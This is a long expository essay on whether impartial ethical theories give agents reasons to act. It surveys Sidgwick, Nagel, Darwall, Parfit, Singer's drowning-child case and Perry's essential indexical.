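# Can Impartial Ethics Give Reasons to Act Without Relations Between Self and Others?

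## What the question asks

Impartial ethical theories judge what people should do without counting anyone's interests for more because of whose they are. The best known is utilitarianism, the view that people ought to do whatever produces the most welfare, no matter who enjoys it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) recounts an infamous example that the English philosopher William Godwin gave in 1793. A building is on fire, and Godwin can save either Archbishop Fénelon, whose writing will benefit thousands, or a chambermaid. Godwin would save Fénelon even if the chambermaid were his own wife or mother. He asked what "magic" there is in the pronoun "my" that could overturn this verdict.

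Many philosophers resist Godwin's conclusion, and some trace the fault to the impartial standpoint itself. Some critics object that we can rank outcomes from this standpoint, but that the ranking gives no particular person a reason to act, because a reason must have force from the point of view of the person who must act. Others accept that it gives people reasons to act, but deny that these reasons explain why you owe an act to someone, or why you wrong her by not doing it. They think this explanation has to start from the claims that people make on one another. Whether either objection succeeds depends on distinctions that everyday talk of "reasons" blurs.

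### Reasons and motives

A **normative reason** is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not it moves the person who has it. A **motivating reason** is the consideration in light of which someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce childhood obesity is a normative reason to introduce it, and if she acts because of that fact, it is also her motivating reason. If she acts instead to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the reduction in obesity counts just as much in favour of the tax, but it is not her motivating reason. Othello kills Desdemona for her supposed infidelity, but she has been faithful, so his motivating reason does not count in favour of killing her.

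Reasons against an act can outweigh reasons for it. The fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but the fact that it will embarrass someone may be a stronger reason not to. So if a stranger's pain gives you a reason to help her, we still don't know how strong that reason is or whether you ought to help her, all things considered. Someone can accept impartial reasons and still think that other reasons usually outweigh them.

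Acting on a reason also takes more than having the right fact in mind. Suppose you run into a burning house to rescue a trapped child, but only because you expect praise and a reward. In a sense the child's danger leads you to go in, but you aren't responding to it as the moral reason it is. A claim that impartial considerations "move" people could therefore mean only that they help cause people to act, even if people don't respond to them as moral reasons.

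Internalists and externalists disagree about how tightly the two kinds of reason connect. **Internalists** hold that a consideration is a normative reason for you only if it bears some special relation to your psychology, for instance to your desires. **Externalists** deny this. *Reasons internalism* (Lord and Plunkett 2017) gives examples for each side. One appears to support internalism: Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley hates it, so the fact that there will be dancing at a party seems to be a reason for Ronnie to go but not for Bradley. Externalists, however, think that if someone is in need and you could easily help, you have a reason to help whatever you happen to want. They also think you have no reason to spend your life counting blades of grass, even if you want to.

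(Philosophers use "internalism" for other theses too, among them the thesis that nobody sincerely judges that she has a reason without being somewhat motivated. That is a claim about judgments, and one can accept it while rejecting internalism about reasons.)

The answer depends a good deal on which version of internalism one accepts. On the Humean version, named after David Hume, you have a reason to do something only if it would serve a desire you actually have. If helping a stranger in pain would serve none of your desires, her pain gives you no reason to help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) illustrates the problem with Hitler's order of genocide. Most people want to hold both that the order was wrong whatever he desired and that its wrongness gave him a reason not to give it, but these claims together are inconsistent with the Humean version.

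Other internalists require only that a consideration would move you under some ideal condition, such as full information or full rationality. Michael Smith expects that all agents would converge on the same desires under such a condition. Richard Joyce does not, because he thinks the desires people would end up with depend on the ones they started with. If Smith is right, an internalist can accept that a stranger's pain gives everyone a reason to relieve it. Bernard Williams, who coined the term "internal reasons", thought that the burden of proof lay with those who expect such agreement. Internalism is therefore an objection to impartial reasons only when combined with the claim that people who deliberate soundly would still end up with different desires.

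### Standpoints and the form of reasons

The **third-person standpoint**, or impartial standpoint, is a view of a situation in which you are one person among the rest, and no one's interests count for more because of who they are or how they are related to you. In *The Limits of Objectivity*, Thomas Nagel (1979) examines how far objectivity can reach in ethics and the philosophy of mind. The **first-person standpoint** is the view you take when you decide what to do yourself. In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, Stephen Darwall (2007) adds the **second-person standpoint**, the view people take when they make claims on one another's conduct and acknowledge such claims.

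Reasons themselves differ in form. You can state an **agent-neutral reason** without referring back to the person who has it. The statement of an **agent-relative reason** has to refer back to that person. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2005) makes the difference exact. Suppose you have reason to phone a friend because the call would make her happy. If what counts is that someone will be happy, the principle behind your reason is this:

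> For any person *p* and any act *A*: if *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

A stranger whom your call would please just as much would then give you just as much reason to phone. If instead it counts that she is *your* friend, the principle becomes:

> For any person *p* and any act *A*: if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

The only change is that *p* now appears in the condition, and this is all that makes the principle agent-relative. Both principles apply to everyone, but "make someone happy" gives everyone the same aim, while "make *p*'s friend happy" gives people different aims because they have different friends.

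Agent-relative reasons need not be selfish. Egoism, on which each person has reason to promote only her own welfare, is an agent-relative theory, but "I promised" is also an agent-relative reason, and Darwall points out that it does not depend on your preferences or values. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009), Nagel's agent-relative reasons include reasons of autonomy, which limit how much impersonal value can require of you; deontological reasons, which forbid you to maltreat people even to prevent more maltreatment overall; and reasons of obligation to those close to you. He was less confident about the last group, which he thought a purely agent-neutral account of value might accommodate.

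The form of a reason is distinct from the standpoint from which someone sees it, though the two are easily confused. Someone with no stake in the matter can see that parents have reasons to look after their own children. She sees a fact about parents, and that fact gives each parent a reason to do something different. The standpoints also do not exclude one another. Pauer-Studer (2010), in *The Moral Standpoint*, notes that Darwall regards the second-person standpoint as a version of the first-person one, since its reasons are agent-relative.

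Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian philosopher, doubts that the distinction between agent-neutral and agent-relative best explains the force of values. She argues that values are intersubjective, rather than subjective or objective, and rest on the structure of personal relations. If she is right, starting by asking whether a reason is neutral or relative leaves out the relation that produced it. The distinction is still useful for sorting clear cases, and both sides use it.

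### Kinds of impartiality

Impartiality in its broadest sense is a formal notion that means ignoring certain differences between people. On Bernard Gert's definition, roughly, you are impartial toward a group in some respect if and only if your actions in that respect are not influenced at all by which of its members benefit or are harmed. Being impartial in this sense need not involve morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on impartiality gives the example of a serial killer who picks victims for their resemblance to a celebrity and is entirely impartial about their jobs and religions. Another of its examples is a parent who flips a coin to decide which of two sons gets an heirloom. The coin flip is impartial between the sons, but it is wrong because the parent has already promised the heirloom to one of them.

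Substantive moral impartiality requires more. Brad Hooker, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, describes it as equal concern for the good of each, so a benefit or harm to one person matters morally as much as a benefit or harm of the same size to anyone else. It does not require treating everyone alike, which in Godwin's fire would mean letting both Fénelon and the chambermaid burn.

Hooker distinguishes using equal concern as a direct guide to everyday decisions from applying rules impartially and from assessing impartially which rules are good. Suppose a rule says you should favour your family when you are giving away your own time or money and the benefits would be about the same size. You can apply that rule impartially by attending only to the distinctions it makes. You might also endorse it on impartial grounds, because everyone's interests, weighed equally, are better served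 where people follow it. Equal concern as a daily guide, by contrast, would require you to give up both kidneys and your heart whenever doing so would save three other people. Much of the ridicule of impartial ethics is aimed at this daily use of equal concern, so a defender who uses impartiality only to choose rules can avoid it.

### One dose of medicine

Suppose you have bought the only available dose of a medicine, and it would end the severe pain of a woman you have never met.

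Suppose a woman is in pain and you are holding medicine that would relieve it. The fact that it would relieve her pain is an agent-neutral reason to give it to her, and the third-person standpoint is enough to show this. The reason doesn't depend on who you are. It falls to you only because you happen to have the medicine, and if a nurse had it instead, the reason would be hers. The woman needn't ask for the medicine or even be conscious.

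If your own child has the same illness, then from the third-person standpoint there are two patients and one dose, and nothing favours either patient if both suffer equally. The fact that one of them is your child breaks the tie. This is an agent-relative reason, which you can see from the first-person standpoint because you can say "this child is *mine*" and the nurse cannot. Hooker thinks common moral opinion is right to allow and often to require such favouring, but within two limits. It covers only what is yours to give, so a hospital pharmacist may not slip the hospital's last dose to her son. The difference in benefit can also be too large, and he thinks it would be wrong to give your mother one more minute of happy life when you could give a stranger another decade.

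If there is again no child, but yesterday you promised the woman the dose, then "I promised it to her" is also an agent-relative reason, because the promise was yours. You can find it by asking what you have committed yourself to. From the second-person standpoint, you can also see that the woman can demand the dose. She can release you from the promise, which the nurse cannot do on her behalf, and she has grounds for complaint if you give the medicine to someone else. Philosophers call this a directed duty, meaning that you owe it to a particular person and wrong them if you break it. The duty can also outlast the reason to relieve her pain, because the dose is still promised to her even if her pain stops this morning.

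If someone is in pain and you could end it by giving her a painkiller, everyone in the dispute might agree that this is a reason to give it to her, even if you never promised her anything. They could agree on that without agreeing that she is entitled to demand it.

### Three questions

Someone who asks whether impartial ethics can give reasons to act may want to know any of the following.

1. *Reasons.* Does the fact that the medicine would relieve a stranger's pain count in favour of giving it, for anyone who is in a position to do so?
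2. *Motivation.* Can that fact move anyone, without help from affection, loyalty or self-interest?
3. *Obligation.* Can it explain why you must give her the medicine, and why you would wrong her by keeping it?

Whether impartial considerations can motivate people bears on whether they are reasons only if reasons and motivation are linked. If, as some internalists hold, every reason must be able to move the person who has it, then an impartial consideration that could move nobody is not a reason. Externalists can still count it as one. The link is disputed even outside ethics. Nate loves successful surprise parties, and one is waiting for him at home. That looks like a reason for him to go home, but he can't act on it, because learning of the party would spoil the surprise. Some philosophers conclude that a reason need not be able to move anyone. Others deny that Nate has this reason, though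 they allow that going home would be good for him. Captain Sullenberger, who landed an airliner safely after its engines lost all thrust, said afterwards that he had not been thinking about the loss of life and suggested that this would have distracted him. Yet the threat to life was surely a reason for what he did. So an impartial consideration may count in favour of an act even when the agent does better not to dwell on it, and its absence from people's thoughts is weak evidence that it isn't a reason.

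Darwall answers yes about reasons but no about obligation. He accepts that a person's pain can give anyone able to relieve it an agent-neutral reason to do so. But he understands an obligation as something that others have the authority to demand of you and hold you accountable for. He imagines a man who scrupulously avoids stepping on people's feet and thinks he has the weightiest reasons to do so, but denies that he answers to anyone for it. A man could hand over the medicine with the same attitude. According to Darwall, such a person cannot consistently think that he is morally obligated to act as he does, and no premise about how good it would be for the pain to stop can establish that others have the authority to demand his help. Darwall says this is compatible with utilitarianism, but utilitarians would have to argue for their theory from assumptions about what people may demand of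 one another.

Conversely, someone could accept an impartial standard of right and wrong and still conclude that a person who cares nothing for strangers has no reason to comply with it. This view would follow Philippa Foot, who argued in 1972 that an act can be wrong even when a particular person has no reason not to do it.

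## The case that impartial considerations are reasons for everyone

### Sidgwick's axioms

The modern case for impartial reasons goes back to Henry Sidgwick. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick (1907) looked for ethical principles that anyone could see to be true by thinking carefully about what they mean. A few very abstract principles passed this test, but most everyday rules failed. "Keep your promises", for example, sounds self-evident until you ask about promises obtained by force or fraud.

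His axiom of justice is that if it would be wrong for B to treat A in some way, it can't be right for A to treat B in that way merely because they are two different people. There has to be some difference in what they are like or in their circumstances. His axiom of prudence is that you should not care less about a part of your life merely because it comes later, although you may discount it for being uncertain. The axiom of benevolence matters most for impartial ethics, and Sidgwick built it from two claims:

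1. From the point of view of the universe, nobody's good is more important than an equal good of somebody else.
2. A rational being is bound to aim at good in general, as far as he can bring it about, and not only at some part of it.

Sidgwick inferred that you must care about another person's good as much as your own, unless their good is smaller, or you are less sure what it is or less able to promote it.

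Sidgwick wrote of the "point of view" of the universe, but he apologised for the phrase in a parenthesis, as the universe has no point of view. Later impartialists replaced the universe with an imagined person, such as the fully informed judge of ideal observer theory or John Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone. The phrase matters less than the step from Sidgwick's first claim, which only ranks outcomes, to his second, that we should aim at whatever ranks highest. A critic could accept the ranking and still ask what it has to do with her. Sidgwick thought the second claim was as self-evident as the first, so he did not overlook the gap between ranking outcomes and having a reason to act.

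Sidgwick did not think that this refuted the egoist, though. If an egoist says that his own happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, Sidgwick can reply that other people's happiness must be just as good from there. But Sidgwick found no argument that would move an egoist who says only that he ought to aim at his own happiness. He even thought the egoist had common sense on his side, because the difference between one person and another is real and fundamental, and each person is concerned with how his own life goes in a way that he is not concerned with how other lives go. Someone could grant that benevolence is self-evident and still think it irrational to sacrifice his own happiness to any other end.

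It seemed rational to Sidgwick both to do what is best overall and to pursue your own interest, but these conflict whenever doing what is best overall would leave you worse off. He called this the dualism of practical reason. He could not show from experience that duty and self-interest always coincide. A God who rewarded virtue would make them coincide, but Sidgwick left open whether ethics' need for such a God is any reason to believe in one.

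He also noticed that if an egoist may ask why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's, then a person who lives for the moment may ask why he should give up a pleasure today for a larger one next year. The egoist wants to reject the second question but keep asking the first, and it isn't obvious that he can.

### From prudence to altruism

Nagel turned this comparison into an argument in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). He used "altruism" to mean acting on the reasons that other people's interests directly give us, without relying on sympathy or hope of a return. It did not have to involve affection or self-sacrifice. He hoped to show that reason requires altruism of anyone who takes other people to be real.

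Nagel started with prudence. Suppose you will be living in Italy next year and will then have a reason to speak Italian, but you have no wish to study it today. Most people would still say that next year's reason gives you a reason to start now, whatever you currently want. Nagel explains this by saying that you think of the present as one time among others in your life, all equally real. A person who could see no reason to act until the day arrived would be treating the present as if it were the only real time.

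Nagel then made the same argument about persons. In 1970 he used "objective" for what the rest of the literature calls agent-neutral reasons and "subjective" for agent-relative ones, but he did not mean that subjective reasons are imaginary. His example was a man, T.N., whose gouty toes someone is about to step on.

1. T.N. judges, "I have a reason to move my foot." In judging this he accepts a justification for moving it. Nagel called this acceptance the judgment's *motivational content*, because it is enough to explain why T.N. moves his foot when he does.
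2. The content doesn't depend on the tense. If T.N. judges today that he will have a reason to protect his toes tomorrow, he accepts a justification that he can already act on, for instance by looking for thicker boots.
3. T.N. is also one person among others who are equally real. So he must be able to describe his whole situation impersonally, as the situation of someone called T.N., and lose nothing except the information about which person he is.
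4. The impersonal judgment "T.N. has a reason to move his foot" must therefore have motivational content as well. If the content arrived only when he added "and I am T.N.", the impersonal judgment would have lost the justification.
5. A subjective reason can't meet this demand. "T.N. has a reason to promote T.N.'s interests" justifies something for T.N., but gives nobody who considers it impersonally a reason to want anything. If the reason is instead one for anyone to want those toes unhurt, you can accept it without knowing who you are.
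6. So if T.N. thinks that he has a reason at all, and regards himself as one person among others, he must take it to be objective. The owner of the heel then has a reason too.

Nagel called the refusal of step 4 **practical solipsism**. Ordinary solipsism is the belief that nobody else has a mind. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, describes the practical kind as the view that one is more real than others. A practical solipsist may say that other people have minds. But he accepts justifications in his own case that disappear when he thinks of himself as merely someone, and Nagel thought such a person was refusing to see himself as one person among many.

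There is a homelier version, which Korsgaard (1993), in *The Reasons We Can Share*, draws out. When someone is tormenting a stranger, we ask him, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" According to Nagel, the tormentor should see that he wouldn't only dislike it. He would resent it, and in resenting it he would be thinking that the other person had a reason to stop, namely that he himself doesn't like it. To that other person he would be just some stranger. So he already expects a stranger's dislike of pain to count as a reason for other people, and he has to apply this to the stranger in front of him. (Darwall thinks resentment shows something else, an authority to demand that the tormentor stop.)

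If the argument works, it is very strong, because it resolves both the question about reasons and the question about motivation without relying on anyone's kindness.

### Why few philosophers think it works

The most damaging reply came from Sturgeon (1974), in *Altruism, Solipsism, and the Objectivity of Reasons*. *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* (Thomas, 2026) describes it in detail. In one of Sturgeon's examples, a baseball player believes that the runner on first base has a reason to try to steal second. The belief is stated impersonally, and the reason is presumably subjective, since the fielders have no reason to want the runner to succeed. But the player also knows that he is the runner, so surely the belief can move him.

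To get the result in step 5, Nagel has to say that the player must ignore who he is while he makes the impersonal judgment. Sturgeon argues that Nagel also needs a second assumption, about when a judgment can motivate. It motivates the player if he recognises it as a judgment about his own reasons, or if it helps him infer something about them. These assumptions conflict. A player who is ignoring who he is can't recognise any reason as his own, so no impersonal judgment can motivate him, and objective reasons fail the test along with subjective ones. If he may use the knowledge of who he is, both kinds pass, so the test doesn't distinguish them in either case.

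Nagel could drop the second assumption and say that a judgment about an objective reason motivates us directly, even before we work out who we are. An agent would then want the pain to stop without first thinking about their own reasons. This view isn't absurd, but it nearly assumes what the argument was supposed to prove. The agent must also still get from "someone ought to stop this" to "I ought to", and many critics of impartial ethics think that step requires a first-person judgment.

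Piper doubts that the person who refuses step 4 has to be a solipsist. I might think of myself as *me* and of everyone else as "someone", never quite applying impersonal judgments to myself, and still feel strong sympathy for other people and vividly sense that they are real. That wouldn't give me the universal principle Nagel wants, since my sympathies might have limits, but it would show that I don't think other people are less real than I am. Piper agrees with Nagel that someone who accepts an impersonal view of himself has given up much of what solipsism rests on, but it is hard to get from there to altruism.

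Piper's other main criticism is about motivation. Even if a justification is impersonal and inescapable, a person's acceptance of it is a psychological event that may or may not happen. If accepting it is what motivates the person, the motivation still depends on something first-personal. This seems right, but it weakens Nagel's position less than it might appear to. It means that a person can fail to be moved by an impartial reason, which externalists have always accepted without concluding that the reason isn't there. Piper also allows that Nagel has given some ground for thinking that the motivating event need not be a desire.

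Piper adds that the conclusion is too strong. If I accept a justification for acting whenever I judge that there is an objective reason, it is hard to see how I could ever be justified in declining to help, since someone always needs it. A defender can answer that reasons compete, and that an objective reason to help one person may be outweighed by an objective reason to do something else. But this answer allows only objective reasons to compete. It gives no weight to the fact that a project or a child is mine, and many people will think that this was exactly Piper's worry.

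Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, goes further than either of them and contends that any argument of this kind must fail. But Thomas quotes Michael Ridge, who called Nagel's argument ingenious and thought Nagel might have abandoned it too early.

Thomas himself has tried to repair it in *Dianoia*, Boston College's undergraduate philosophy journal. He imagines an impersonal observer who knows every fact about everyone, including what it feels like to be each person, and who controls everyone's actions. The observer has no reason to make person A favour A over B. Suppose the observer then "jumps" into A's mind. Thomas argues that he learns nothing by doing so, even though he seems to discover that he is A and that A's happiness will now be his. The observer already knew that A feels like A, and "I am A" only repeats this from inside A's experience. So the discovery can't give him a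 new reason to favour A, and can only tell him which body he controls and therefore which acts are open to him.

This avoids Sturgeon's objection, because nobody has to forget who he is. But an egoist would reject the assumption that only facts about the contents of the world can generate reasons. He thinks that my relation to my own future matters to what I should do, whether or not it adds an item to an omniscient being's list. Thomas concedes that knowing which person you are fixes what you can do, so this knowledge matters in deliberation, and the egoist will ask why it fixes only that. Thomas more or less points out a further difficulty himself. His observer treats people equally because he has no reason to do otherwise, but nobody has yet shown that the observer has a reason to promote anyone's interests. So even if the argument succeeds, it removes the special reason to help yourself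 without supplying a reason to help a stranger. It is an interesting student paper, but it doesn't restore Nagel's old conclusion.

### What Nagel kept

Nagel soon weakened his conclusion. In a postscript that Korsgaard quotes, he said that the argument shows only that every subjective reason has a corresponding objective one, and that subjective reasons might keep some force of their own. By *The View from Nowhere* (1986), he no longer claimed that every subjective reason has an objective counterpart. *Going Nowhere* (1990) points out that the later book tries to give the personal standpoint due weight, which the earlier one did not.

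Nagel's newer argument for impartial reasons is much simpler. He imagines a man in hospital with severe burns, who sees why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller and why his groaning neighbour's pain gives the neighbour a reason to want one too. But the man can't see why the neighbour's pain should give *him* a reason to want the neighbour to have one. Nagel thinks this is a crazy question, because the awfulness of the neighbour's pain is itself the reason. People who demand a further justification assume that reasons must start from what the agent already cares about, and Nagel sees no ground for putting the burden of proof on those who reject that assumption.

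Nagel offers some support for the view that pain is bad no matter whose it is. If pain were bad only for the person who has it, I would have to believe, when I look at myself from outside, that I have a reason to take an aspirin but there is no reason for me to have one. Nagel finds this very peculiar, though an egoist could tolerate it. However, pain makes anyone who has it want it to stop, without training or theory, whereas I choose my ambitions and they reflect my values. Nagel therefore thinks it is natural to treat pain's badness as independent of whose pain it is.

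J. L. Mackie objected that objective values would be very strange things. Nagel answers that the badness of pain is just the fact that anyone who can look at the world objectively has a reason to want the pain to stop, not an additional thing in the world. Others object that nothing seems to matter when viewed from far enough away. Nagel replies that we couldn't tell whether anything had value if we started with only a view from nowhere, but we also know how things seem to the people who live in the world, and we can use this as evidence. This concedes to the critics of impartiality that our *knowledge* of impartial reasons depends on what pain is like from the inside, but it doesn't follow that the reasons themselves hold only for the sufferer.

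If I badly want to become a first-rate pianist, I have a reason to practise, perhaps as strong as my reason to get rid of a headache. You have a reason to want my headache gone but almost none to care whether I practise. You can understand my reason to practise without sharing it, because it comes from an aim that I adopted. So someone can have a reason to do something without everyone having a reason to want it done. This view can still require a lot of us when other people are in pain. Nagel says that if you and a stranger are both injured, you have one dose of painkiller, and the stranger's pain is much worse, you should give him the dose.

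Nagel also came to take seriously reasons that depend on how one person treats another. In his example, you have crashed your car on a lonely road at night, and your passengers are badly hurt. At the only house nearby, a frightened old woman locks herself in the bathroom, leaving you with her small grandchild. She might tell you where her car keys are if you twisted the child's arm outside the door. Most people hesitate, even though a twisted arm is a much smaller evil than leaving your friends without a doctor. If only the total of pain and injury counted, they would have no reason to hesitate. Nagel wasn't certain that such reasons are valid, and he found it puzzling that you could have a reason not to twist a child's arm that isn't equally a reason to stop someone else from twisting it.

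Some impartialists think Nagel conceded too easily. In *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, a review of work by Nagel and others, Kagan (1984) complains that almost everyone accepts without argument the objection that consequentialism, the view that we must always bring about the best outcome, demands too much. Feeling free to pursue our own projects when we could do more good elsewhere doesn't show that we are free to do so. A limit on what morality demands needs a justification. Nagel's account of ambitions helps justify one by explaining why my reasons to practise aren't yours, but it doesn't establish how much weight those reasons have against your broken leg.

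Korsgaard raises a different problem, which is that "a reason for everyone" is ambiguous. It could mean that suffering is bad in itself and therefore gives everyone a reason. Or it could mean that your suffering is bad for you, and becomes a reason for the rest of us because of the attitude people take to one another. On the first reading, you can add up the suffering of different people and aim for the smallest total. On the second, the total isn't bad for anyone, so it may make no sense to add suffering up. She thinks Nagel switches between the two readings, since he writes both that suffering is bad, period, and that there is nothing a cockroach should do if it can't think about what to do. Many critics of impartial ethics could welcome the second reading, because it lets them accept that a stranger's pain gives everyone a reason while holding that a relation between people makes it one.

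### Evolution and Sidgwick's dualism

Nagel did not give a proof that Sidgwick's egoist would have to answer. In *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) try to settle the dualism by asking where our belief in each principle comes from. If we believe something only because believing it helped our ancestors to have children, and we would have come to believe it whether or not it was true, then the fact that it seems obvious is not much evidence for it. Philosophers call this a debunking explanation. A standard example concerns the belief that incest is always wrong, which may exist because inbreeding raises the risk of genetic disorders.

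Sharon Street used evolutionary explanations of our values against everyone who believes in objective moral truths. She argued that evolution selects for survival and has shaped what we value. So if moral truths exist independently of us, either our values match them only by luck or we need to explain why seeing moral truths would have helped anyone survive, which looks hard to do.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that natural selection easily explains why people care most about themselves and their children. But it's hard to see how it could favour the belief that a stranger's good matters as much as your own, since people who acted on this belief would lose out to people who didn't. They suggest that we reached the belief by reasoning. Selection gave us a general capacity to reason because reasoning is useful, and the same capacity lets us see truths that don't help us survive, such as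 those of higher mathematics. They add that careful thinkers in many traditions, including Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu ones, have reached something like universal benevolence. If the evolutionary explanation undermines egoism but not benevolence, reason no longer supports both.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, grants them all of this for the sake of argument but still thinks the strategy defeats itself. The principle of universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what anyone's good is. To get any guidance from it, we have to add a further claim, for example that suffering is bad. But the belief that pain is bad may be the easiest of all our evaluative beliefs to explain by natural selection, since an animal that enjoyed injury would leave few descendants. So if an evolutionary origin takes away our justification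 for favouring our children, it also takes away our justification for thinking that suffering is bad. We would then have a principle of impartiality but no justified belief about what is good for anyone.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer foresaw some of this. They answered that if *every* theory of well-being can be debunked, none has an advantage over the others, and we are left with whatever reasons we had before. Kahane compares this to a case where people disagree about why their cult leader is great, then learn that they all believe in him because they were brainwashed. They should stop believing that he is great unless they find independent evidence, rather than resume their disagreement.

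We might defend the belief that pain is bad by saying that we can see it is true when we reflect, wherever the belief came from. Nagel says roughly this about the burns ward. But a parent can say the same about her reason to save her own child first, and Kahane can't see how to accept one conviction and reject the other. I think he is right as far as evolutionary arguments go, but this doesn't count against the impartial principle itself. Kahane says as much when he advises utilitarians to defend their view on other grounds.

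The argument may also fail to undermine egoism. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, a paper that takes its title from theirs, notes that we would expect natural selection to favour a mixture of self-concern and concern for kin. Pure egoism leaves out the concern for kin, so it is about as far from this mixture as pure impartiality is. He also doubts that the religious traditions support their position, because those traditions mostly tie beneficence to roles and reciprocity, which is far from the point of view of the universe, and most of them approve of some self-love.

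Crisp has nevertheless moved towards the impartial side, for reasons that have little to do with evolution. He asks us to treat the utilitarian principle as stating one reason among others. Suppose two acts involve exactly the same injustice and differ only in that one produces more happiness. He thinks no reasonable person would say it could be rational to choose the act that produces less. He then compares two distant planets. On one, rational beings throw away value for no reason, which seems irrational. On the other, they give no weight to whether a benefit goes to themselves, which just seems very unselfish.

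This is probably the most persuasive form of the impartialist case, partly because it is a modest claim that allows promises, rights and family ties to outweigh the reason to do good. An egoist will still say that he sees nothing rational in the second planet. Crisp, who once defended a version of the dualism, has become cautious about such disagreements. He thinks that philosophers who disagree with equally able people should suspend judgement about who is right, even though their own view will still seem true to them.

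### Parfit's middle position

Derek Parfit thought, in *On What Matters* (2011), that we have impartial reasons to care about anyone's well-being, and partial reasons to care especially about our own and that of people close to us. When the two conflict, we often have *sufficient* reason to act on either. A reason is sufficient when no reason to act otherwise is stronger. So if you could save either your own life or the lives of several strangers, either choice might be rational.

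Sidgwick had allowed something similar, but he gave no way to compare the two kinds of reasons. On his view, reason couldn't settle a conflict between avoiding a slight loss to yourself and giving other people an enormous benefit. Parfit thought that we can compare partial and impartial reasons, though only very roughly. It isn't reasonable to let a million people die to spare yourself a minute of discomfort. But if you must choose between saving your own life and saving five others, there may be no exact answer about how the reasons compare, however carefully we think about it.

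Parfit answers the critic who says that impartial considerations give no one a reason to act. He holds that they do give such reasons, which sometimes prevail over competing reasons. But his position won't satisfy the impartialist who wants to show that you *must* give the medicine to the stranger, because in many conflicts it implies only that you may. De Lazari-Radek and Singer wanted the stronger result. A reviewer of their 2014 book, *The Point of View of the Universe*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes them as siding with Sidgwick in seeking to defend act utilitarianism, which Parfit abandons in his own theory.

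### The child in the pond

Most people who feel the force of an impartial reason get it from a case that Peter Singer published in 1972, rather than from an axiom. You are walking past a shallow pond and see a small child drowning in it. You can wade in and pull the child out, and the only harm to you will be muddy clothes. Almost everyone agrees that you ought to do it.

Singer thinks a general principle explains why you ought to save a child drowning in a pond. If you can prevent something bad from happening without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, you ought to do it. The child isn't yours, you have promised nothing, and you needn't like children. Your reason to wade in seems to be only that doing so will save the child's life. Anyone else standing there would have the same reason. Singer observes that his principle applies regardless of how far away the person in need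 is or how many others could help. When he wrote, refugees from East Bengal were dying from lack of food and shelter, and he concluded that people in rich countries had to help them for the same reason they would wade into the pond.

A relational theorist, who thinks that obligations come from relations between people, will agree that you should save the child but dispute Singer's explanation. The case involves more of a relation than Singer acknowledges. You have come across this particular child, you may be the only person who can reach him in time, and if you walk on you will have left him to drown. She can say that he has a claim on you, and that you would wrong him by ignoring it. Nagel lists the special claim of immediacy among the possible reasons that depend on other people's claims, because distress in the same room strikes us so differently from distress far away. If that is what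 moves us at the pond, we can't infer anything about refugees on another continent from our agreement about the pond. Singer replies that being near someone makes us more likely to help but doesn't show that we have more reason to.

She could also widen the claim and say that anyone in danger of death has a claim on anyone who could easily save them, near or far. She would then agree with Singer about most of what we should do. But the relation between rescuer and child would be little more than one person's ability to help another, which Singer's principle already covers, so he could fairly ask what the talk of claims adds.

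A relational account also identifies who has a complaint. Singer's principle implies that if you walk past a drowning child, you act wrongly and the world is worse for it, but it doesn't settle whether you wrong the child. To test whether this matters, suppose that the child is unconscious and has no family, and that nobody will ever learn you were there. You still ought to rescue him. An impartialist will say that no one is making a demand on you and your reason is as strong as before, so it never depended on a demand. A relational theorist will say that the child has a claim to be rescued whether or not he can make it, just as he still owns his shoes while he is asleep.

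## Reasons that start from the agent's own standpoint

Suppose several people are standing around Singer's pond, and you agree that somebody ought to pull the child out. You can believe this and still not move, because you assume that a man in waders is about to go in. You won't get into the water until you think that you are the one who ought to do it. Critics who start from the first-person standpoint all draw conclusions from thoughts like this one, but some draw much stronger conclusions than others. The most modest claim comes from the philosophy of language.

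### The shopper with the torn sack

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail got thicker with every lap. Eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper, and he stopped and straightened the sack in his own cart.

Perry had correctly believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he came to believe "I am making a mess." If we replace "I" with his name, the belief no longer explains why he stopped, unless we add that he believed "I am John Perry," which brings back the "I." A description that fits only him has the same problem. Even if he was thinking of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, he still had to believe "I am that philosopher"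 before he would look in his own cart.

Indexicals are words such as "I", "now" and "this", whose reference depends on who uses them, when and where. Perry calls them essential when no other term can replace them in explaining what someone does. In another of his examples, a professor wants to be on time for a meeting that he knows starts at noon. At noon he is still sitting in his office, and he gets up only when he realises that the meeting starts *now*. In a further example, a man is lost in a wilderness for which he wrote a hiking guide. He knows the way out from Gilmore Lake, but he cannot use this knowledge until he realises that the lake in front of him is Gilmore Lake.

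*Nagel's Internalism*, a chapter of Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, has a moral example of the same kind. You might fervently believe that someone ought to clean up the garbage in your neighbourhood, but do nothing until you also believe "That someone is me." Nagel would call this practical solipsism. Perry's shopper suggests a more innocent explanation. When he saw that the sack was his, he kept the same view of sugar on supermarket floors but found out which person he was in a situation he had already judged correctly.

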